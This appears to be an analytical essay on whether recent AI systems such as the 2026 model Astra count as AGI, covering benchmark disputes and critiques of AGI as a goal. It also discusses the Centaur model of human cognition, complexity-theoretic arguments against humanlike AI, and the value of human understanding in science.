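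*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, criticizes it for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because companies have made promises and signed contracts about "AGI", which nobody does about "general intelligence".

### The claims about Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He also called AGI "blurry" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a similar remark from the launch, that people would later date the creation of AGI to "about this time".

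Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reported his statement on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that it was his second such declaration that year. Huang had an obvious interest in the claim, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, though that doesn't make it false.

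By the time Brockman made his claim, it also no longer affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the two companies changed their agreement in April 2026 so that nothing in it depended on AGI. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI. When a journalist asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied that the word no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft contract and was now more of a mission-level idea.

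The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society conceded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so it assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests. Nobody had run many of these tests on Astra, and even for Turing's imitation game the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

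Astra's benchmark scores were uneven. It solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, but scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

The society also raised the difficulty of deciding what counts as one system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such a proof would surely belong at or near Chen and colleagues' superhuman level. But according to OpenAI, the solution came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra only formalised and verified it. A company's systems can together do what none of them can do alone.

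### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's most striking results came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and then reach it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The score therefore depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

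ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two *harnesses*, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra reasons privately before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning and keeps only the notes that Astra writes for itself. A person playing under these rules would have to reconstruct their thinking from their notes after every move. The provider adapter keeps the reasoning, in a form the testers can't read, and summarises the earlier part of a long game to save space.

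OpenAI had complained about the rules before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and the summaries. OpenAI estimated from the game records that an average human tester would score 48 per cent.

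More effort helped Astra a great deal under the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. This suggests that Astra could work out the games fairly easily and mainly had trouble keeping track of what it had worked out.

Neither figure is more correct than the other. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter is closer to what customers use, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 per cent figure. The choice between them resembles the disagreement over whether outside memory is part of a system or a "contortion" that hides a weakness. Brockman told Stratechery that the difference between remembering by changing internal weights and remembering by writing on a scratchpad was a detail.

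ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as its human baseline. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so Astra's lead over an ordinary player is probably larger. ARC Prize admitted it had been wrong to expect people to stay ahead on efficiency for longer.

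Even so, it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The test also counts only the experience a player gets inside the game. Astra had already learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition, fully applied, would count that too. Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would have read less than we have still applies.

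### Other people's criteria

Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that it may be able to do the task about proofs, but nobody has tested it on all ten.

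Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected one within two or three years. He has proposed a test that involves training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, though almost nobody alive could pass such a test.

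Legg's "minimal AGI" is a much lower standard, requiring roughly the cognitive abilities that people typically have. Even so, in November 2026 he treated it as yet to come, giving a provisional 65 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2028.

Legg and Hassabis, who founded DeepMind together, interpret "what humans can do" differently. Legg takes it to mean what a typical person can do, and Hassabis what at least one person has done. The difference affects how to interpret Goertzel's assessment of Astra. He told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Most people can't do what an experienced AI researcher can, so the first remark is high praise by Legg's standard.

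Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours with a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes with an 80% success rate. The article also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave carelessly, and lost $62,000 in four months.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and an experiment could end them. Others are about what the word should mean:

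| Question | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Can Astra do eight of Marcus and Brundage's tasks? | Yes, if judges can agree about the books |
| Could a system that knew only the science of 1911 find general relativity? | Yes |
| Can Astra run a business for a year? | Yes |
| Does a system have to learn efficiently, or only perform well? | No |
| Is outside memory part of the system? | No |
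| Does AGI need a body? | No |
| Should the comparison be with typical people or the best? | No |

Astra qualifies as AGI under the definitions that Agüera y Arcas, Norvig, and Chen and colleagues used. Nobody has published evidence that it meets the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

Geoffrey Irving, who has led research at the UK's AI Security Institute, has pointed out that a vague target can still give a clear direction from far away. To a walker 200 kilometres from one of two mountains that are 10 kilometres apart, the angle between them may be only about three degrees, so it hardly matters which one she has in mind. When she is 10 kilometres away, the angle could be 45 degrees and she has to choose. In the 2000s, people who wanted a system that learns efficiently and people who wanted one that does most jobs could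 both work on making AI less narrow. Now that a single model can do so much, they might disagree about whether to work next on memory, reliability or robots.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should stop using AGI as a guiding goal. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

1. *Illusion of consensus.* A shared word hides disagreement. OpenAI supplied a good example after they wrote. Within about ten days, by Huxiu's account, Altman said the company wasn't quite at AGI, its chief research officer put it 80 per cent of the way there, and Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era.
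2. *Supercharging bad science.* Vague concepts make it easy to read too much into a result. One group of researchers treated a model's ability to link objects to their wider context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it had anything to do with the human faculty.
3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* Researchers present a choice about values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's formula.
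4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt. For decades the field neglected neural networks with many layers, while industry put its money into expert systems.
5. *Generality debt.* Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions about what it is for. An engineer can test a bridge under its normal load, but a "universal algorithm" has no normal conditions of use.
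6. *Normalised exclusion.* The people a system affects have no say in its goals. Image-recognition software from large companies labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, a failure that a wider range of people might have caught early.

The examples show that these are real problems, but they are weaker evidence against AGI in particular. The photo-labelling scandal of 2015 concerned an ordinary, narrow product. The history of neural networks arguably counts in favour of AGI as a goal, because DeepMind and OpenAI, which both aimed for AGI from the start, were among the most determined backers of deep learning. The charge against universal intelligence is also a little unfair. Legg and Hutter chose to give simple environments more weight, but they argued for that choice openly, and it is hard to see whose political interests it serves.

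The illusion of consensus and generality debt are the most convincing as problems with AGI itself. If a company says its product is for everything, nobody can say exactly when the product has failed.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state highly specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They consider the reply that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. They accept that careful definitions help, and credit DeepMind's levels with setting out the disagreements openly. But they think people value AGI mainly because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word is now too hyped for any definition to fix the problem.

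If the field must have a single aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. This aim is at least as vague and as deeply disputed as AGI. They defend it by pointing to established ways of finding out whether a technology meets the needs of its users or of patients. These methods work well for a particular product, which is a good argument for specific goals, but they don't make the single aim any clearer.

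### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues object to using humans as the model of generality for AGI, because humans are specialists. We evolved to be good at what kept our ancestors alive, such as walking, seeing and dealing with one another, and we can't perceive most of what we are bad at. Most people, for example, can't find their way by echo as bats do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an inexpensive program beats him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

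In December 2025, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that no finite system can be good at everything, but argued that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people never have enough of these, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

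They are right about the fraction. Consider rules that give a yes or no answer after looking at 30 yes-or-no facts. There are $2^{30}$ combinations of facts, or about a billion, so there are

$$2^{2^{30}}$$

possible rules, a number with more than 300 million digits. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so learning one means memorising about a billion answers. But nobody wants to learn a rule with no pattern, and no machine could learn most of them efficiently either. A failure that every possible mind shares is a poor reason to call people narrow.

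Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. With enough time and memory, a programmable computer from the 1950s can also compute anything computable, but it isn't intelligent. People seem remarkable for how many useful things they can learn within a few years, and both sides accept that.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they would judge by how quickly a system learns. They expect specialized systems to learn fastest. Any method does well by making assumptions that suit its problem, and a system that trains on unrelated tasks may get worse at each of them. AlphaFold succeeded because its designers built everything around proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues would therefore use separate systems to predict protein structures and to fold laundry.

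The argument holds when two systems have the same resources and the tasks have little in common. When tasks share a structure, training on one can help with another, and text turned out to contain a lot of shared structure. A general system can also use a specialized one, as a language model could by running AlphaFold. ARC-AGI-3, which scores players on how much experience they need in an unfamiliar game, is probably the existing test closest to their own measure. Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the human baseline on it.

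They also use their goal to recommend certain methods, especially *world models*, which predict how a situation will develop so that a system can plan. They doubt that models which write one word at a time can work reliably over long stretches. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and a single error is fatal, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

A model that makes one error in every thousand steps would complete 5,000 steps without an error less than 1 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects its mistakes, which current agents do constantly. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds world models, so he too has an interest in how the field describes its goal.

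### A political objection

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, focus more on power than on science. They argue that AGI is a vague promise of abundance that lets technology companies collect enormous investments, including public money, and avoid accountability. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. When Hanna and Bender wrote, the House of Representatives had just voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which they thought promises of AGI had helped to motivate. The Senate later removed the ban. In their view, promises of AGI distract from problems that governments could start solving now.

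Part of their case depends on the claim that chatbots are good only at predicting words. That claim was already doubtful in 2025, and it is much harder to defend for a model that can learn unfamiliar games and check proofs in fluid dynamics. The political argument holds without it, because a company can use a promise to escape regulation whether or not it can keep the promise. If it can, the question of who controls the result becomes more urgent.

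Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made nearly the opposite accusation, that some people deny that AGI exists because they fear its economic effects. They wanted to separate what AI can do from what society should do about it. Both sides would do well to follow that approach, and Hanna and Bender could do so without giving up their strongest points.

The best reply to all these critics is still Irving's, that a distant goal can be useful without being exact. The goal of AGI helped a small group of researchers avoid narrow tasks when those brought most of the rewards, and some of the companies that adopted it later built the most general systems so far. This doesn't prove that the goal caused their success, since they also had a great deal of money and computing power. The reply also gets weaker as the systems improve, because the goal is no longer so distant and now has to guide immediate decisions.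 For those decisions, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific seems right.

### From AGI to superintelligence

As AGI began to look close, many companies adopted a more ambitious term, superintelligence. Hanna and Bender quote the investor Masayoshi Son, who said at the White House in January 2025 that AGI was coming very soon but "that's not the goal", because artificial superintelligence would follow. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman listed "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" as what his company was trying to build. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Microsoft formed a team to work on what it called humanist superintelligence.

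Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly everything. Changing the goal from AGI to superintelligence therefore shifts the question from how many kinds of things AI can do to how well it does them. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, which may explain why some of them set tests that no ordinary person could pass.

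The American government has broadened the term "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and several companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, though the law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition unchanged.

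Some stated aims have begun to include a limit. In its account of Trump's November 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping, China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to The Next Web, Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

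A limit of this kind needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at position $i$, then over $N$ words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text.

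Human-level perplexity is also not a useful threshold. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse than even quite small language models at guessing the next piece of a text. On this measure, AI exceeded human ability years before anyone at OpenAI spoke of an AGI era, so the companies would have to base their limits on something other than human performance.

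## Whether building AI systems explains minds

OpenAI's Astra can finish an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, but its scores don't explain how people learn games. Success at the engineering goal might still help with the scientific one. The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. A system that does what people do is a candidate explanation of how they do it.
2. Researchers can compare the candidates with data from people and reject those that don't fit.
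3. So anyone who builds such systems helps to explain the mind, intentionally or not.

Newell and Simon relied on something like this when they compared GPS's steps with a student's. The inner steps of a large language model are much harder to read, so most comparisons with people use only its outputs.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They rewrote 160 experiments by hand as plain text, including every choice that each participant made. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that involve gambling, memory, learning and planning. To create the new model, Centaur, they left the original model unchanged and added a small set of adjustable numbers, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size.

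The researchers left a tenth of the participants out of the training data, then tested Centaur on those participants' choices and on experiments that weren't in the dataset. The score is the natural logarithm of perplexity, calculated for people's choices instead of words, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent would score about 0.44, and one that gave it 57 per cent would score about 0.56.

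| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The comparison used 14 of psychologists' existing models, each designed for a particular kind of task. Together they covered most of the experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than these models in all but one experiment. In the task with a third option, the psychologists' model did little better than guessing, which would have scored 1.10.

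Some of these comparisons gave Centaur an advantage. It had trained on similar tasks with more than three options, whereas the rival model's settings came from a task with two. The psychologists' models also used the same settings for every participant, while Centaur was given each person's earlier choices before each prediction and could pick up their habits. Access to those choices can't fully explain Centaur's better results, because Llama was given the same history without the training and did worse.

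Centaur can also simulate participants in an experiment. In the *two-step task*, a player looks for treasure by choosing one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a different planet. Suppose a ship flies to the planet it rarely visits, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, while one who considers the routes will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people use one strategy, some use the other and some mix the two, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same range.

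### Prediction without a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". Several of them work on cognitive architectures, the tradition of Newell's Soar, so they are defending a rival approach, but their main argument is good. A theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows a memory to become easier to recall just because time has passed, or allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. If people did behave like that, Centaur would probably have learned to predict it from the same training.

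Binz and colleagues had tested whether Centaur's behaviour is specifically human. In one study, participants guessed what an opponent would do in simple economic games. Like the people in the original study, Centaur predicted human opponents well (64 per cent correct) and artificial ones badly (35 per cent). So the trained model has some human habits. This doesn't answer the objection from Orr and colleagues that the same method could have produced a model with different habits just as easily.

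Newell's argument for making one program fit many experiments is weaker for Centaur. With 70 billion parameters, Centaur can fit each experiment almost separately, so fitting 160 of them is much less impressive than it would be for Soar. Its success on new experiments is better evidence, since nobody had adjusted it to fit those.

Orr and colleagues also complain that Binz and colleagues never gave the text versions to people. In a go/no-go task, for example, a participant presses a key at one signal and holds back at another. Much of the difficulty is in stopping in time, which someone reading a description of the task doesn't have to do. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends giving models something closer to the problem that the natural system solves, and a transcript of a reaction test is very different from that problem.

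The psychologist Bowers (2025), who co-wrote *Centaur: A model without a theory*, says that Centaur's predictions come from processes unrelated to human performance. His group reported that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about how the two-step task works, without training them on it. These models came close to Centaur's fit, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Models without special training also agreed well with brain scans of people doing the task, and Binz and colleagues had counted such agreement in Centaur's favour. Da Pelo and colleagues call it the *ascription fallacy* to infer that a machine must use human mechanisms because it performs like a human. Their experiment covers only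 one task, and the other systems were language models too, so they may share whatever makes Centaur work. But it shows that a good fit is easier to get than the original results suggested.

### Centaur as an instrument

Binz and colleagues end their article by saying that the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory, so they accept that it isn't one yet. According to Orr and colleagues, the earlier preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), claimed more. The published article's answer to the charge that Centaur explains nothing is a case study.

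Participants in the case study chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated as good or bad. Binz and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better.

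Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the rule did not. In these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. For example, if only the best expert likes product A and only the two worst like product B, counting ratings gives A 1 point and B 2. Weighting the experts' ratings at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from best to worst, gives A 1 point and B 0.375. The original rule used the weights only to break ties, so it clearly favoured B. An equal mixture of the two methods gives A 1 point and B about 1.19, close enough that many people might choose A. When the researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two methods, the score fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

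The explanation here is the short rule, which anyone can read and test. The researchers used Centaur to identify which choices were predictable and therefore worth explaining. This normally requires a large dataset from the same experiment, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues have since used Centaur to improve a simple model step by step until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur.

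This argument for prediction is more modest than the optimist's, and stronger. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) had argued more broadly for neural networks as a general framework for psychology, because their capacity lets researchers study the whole mind as well as single phenomena. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest put less weight on prediction. They compare AI models to tide tables, which predict the tides but don't explain them. The comparison is fair, but an accurate tide table would be very useful to someone trying to correct a theory of tides that kept failing at one harbour.

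### A theorem about imitating people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raised a much more radical objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that building a humanlike mind by machine learning is computationally intractable, meaning that the time or data needed grows astronomically as situations become more complex. They conclude that any system that seems to be such a mind is a "decoy", and that psychologists who treat it as a model of people will misunderstand people.

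They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The engineer's problem, *AI-by-Learning*, has these parts:

- A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and a behaviour is a string from a fixed set $B$.
- $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation $s$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution from which the engineer can draw examples of situations and behaviours.
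- The engineer has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the chance of getting an acceptable behaviour by picking one at random. The margin $\varepsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. This standard is very low, since the method may even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

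The proof relies on a more abstract problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient method can always tell which. Now suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance:

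1. Give it the examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Run it many times, and keep the program that does best on new examples.
3. If that program beats chance by the required margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Dr Ingenia's method can't exist, because it would provide an efficient solution to a problem that has none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system of the next few decades will be wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a feasible way of making and joining the pieces would solve the whole problem.

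### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently in the proof. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn all such distributions, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones.

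Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A model of human chess moves, for instance, can assume the rules of chess. The proof uses none of this structure, so the same argument would also imply that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues restrict $\mathcal{D}$ to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij considers this restriction significant, but replies that it still allows behaviour that nobody has shown to occur in people, such as answering every question with the output of a cryptographic function.

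Another defence starts from the idea, which van Rooij and colleagues mention, that people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, human behaviour might include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary computations in practice. He adds that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. Without those steps, the problem may be unnatural, like predicting what someone will write in a cipher without knowing the key.

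Guerzhoy's objection seems correct. The stronger conclusion is even harder to accept because children learn to behave like people within a few years and from limited examples. If thinking is a kind of computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then some efficient process can learn human behaviour well enough. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children start with useful assumptions about the world, which evolution took a very long time to find. But the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't find a good starting point too, especially when they can study people and read what people have written. Guerzhoy claims only that the feasibility of humanlike AI is still an open question.

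### What the models of 2026 show

The theorem describes what happens as situations become more and more complex, so no finite list of successes could contradict it. It also concerns behaving like people, which is different from doing tasks well. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) calls a system *human-like* if it thinks by processes similar to people's and *human-level* if it thinks as well as people do, and notes that a system can be either without being the other. AI-by-Learning concerns similar behaviour, which requires neither human processes nor human skill.

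In October 2026 OpenAI released many new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Nearly everyone who tries to solve an open problem fails, so these results would mostly be poor imitations of what people do. They therefore don't show that the model thinks like a mathematician, and the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues gives no reason to doubt that machines can do mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues don't clearly separate imitating people from matching their performance, because they write about "human(-like or -level)" cognition as if one proof covered both. Their claim that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up" now looks wrong, at least for performance on tasks.

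Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem, which looks wrong. A random string of letters would almost never be something a person might say in reply to a question, whereas a current language model's reply usually is. Centaur predicted people's choices better than chance in experiments it had not been trained on. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in "trivially simple situations", and might count laboratory tasks and short conversations among them. They would then need to specify how complex a situation has to be before the failures begin. They are right that careful tests find differences between machines and people, including in how language models do arithmetic. But a system can differ from people in many ways and still imitate them far better than chance.

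Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue separately that AGI is mathematically impossible, because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour can't be captured by any model of the kind we can make. They reject high benchmark scores as evidence against this, because the questions may have been in the training data, the tests have flaws, and developers optimise for them. These are good reasons to distrust a particular score, but a model can't have copied a new proof of an open problem from its training data. Their argument is more plausible for open-ended situations in which the past is a poor guide to the future than it is for pure mathematics.

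### Theory without building

Van Rooij and colleagues' advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. They reject *makeism*, their word for the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. There are many ways to sort a list, and brains, computers, water pipes or a group of people could carry them out, so a correctly sorted list is almost no evidence of how it was sorted. Likewise, a correct prediction of what a person will choose is almost no evidence of how they choose.

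They would rather use the theory of computation to test ideas about the mind on paper, without building an AI system. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people always settle on the most coherent combination of their beliefs. If someone has 50 beliefs and can keep or drop each one, there are $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$. Checking a thousand every second would take more than 35,000 years. A cleverer method might not need to check them all, but if the problem is intractable in general, the theory can't be right as it stands. The psychologist might then restrict it to small groups of beliefs, or propose that people settle for a combination that is good enough.

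Like Marr's, the method begins with the problem that the mind solves, but it also requires that a mind could solve the problem in a reasonable time. It is good at eliminating theories but slower at producing them. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this and say that science can't go any faster, though the case study with the experts' ratings suggests that it sometimes can. Binz and colleagues aren't makeists, because they used Centaur to look for a theory rather than treating it as one.

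### Understanding as an aim of its own

Everyone in this dispute assumes that a successful explanation is one that people can understand. Some mathematicians defended that assumption in response to OpenAI's October release. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) report in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that the Association for Human Mathematics called for a vision of science "that centers human understanding". Winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, had also warned that treating mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI can put solutions ahead of understanding.

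Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask what people would lose by leaving science to machines that do it better. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. It could supply a vaccine, but nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is human understanding that a community shares and passes on. Scientists should therefore delegate a task to AI only if two conditions hold:

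- The scientific community can still explain, defend and challenge the results, and keeps the skills to do so.
- Accountable people still decide which questions matter and what the findings mean.

Heidari and Mohseni call a finding *verified* if it has passed accepted checks, and *understood* if people can also explain, defend and contest it. A computer-checked proof that nobody can follow is verified but not understood. They want papers to state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and funders to pay for the work of explaining such results, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. By these definitions, Centaur's accuracy is a verified finding, while the rule about experts' ratings is an understood one. A correct theory of the mind that no person could follow would be only "potential progress" towards the scientific goal of AI.

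The obvious objection is that people may die while scientists try to understand a cure. Heidari and Mohseni would allow doctors to use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In exceptional emergencies, they would even let researchers postpone looking for an explanation. They concede that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones.

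Another objection is that scientists already rely on things they don't personally understand, such as the calculations inside their statistical software. Heidari and Mohseni reply that someone else usually understands them and can answer questions, but that with AI there may be no such person. They cite an experiment in which people who used AI while learning a new programming library later understood the library less well and were worse at finding errors, and did not save a significant amount of time.

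One reason they give for preserving understanding is that people need an independent check on AI. They admit that this reason would be weaker if AI systems were verifiably reliable and shared human aims. Zhu and colleagues start from a case where AI already checks its results better than people could, and argue that people would still need understanding to decide what they want, govern themselves together and satisfy their curiosity. They therefore want engineers to treat understanding as a design requirement, for instance by letting people learn alongside a system while it works. They illustrate the approach with two hypothetical cases, an energy technology discovered by AI and a decision about public investment, but have not yet tested whether it helps people understand more.
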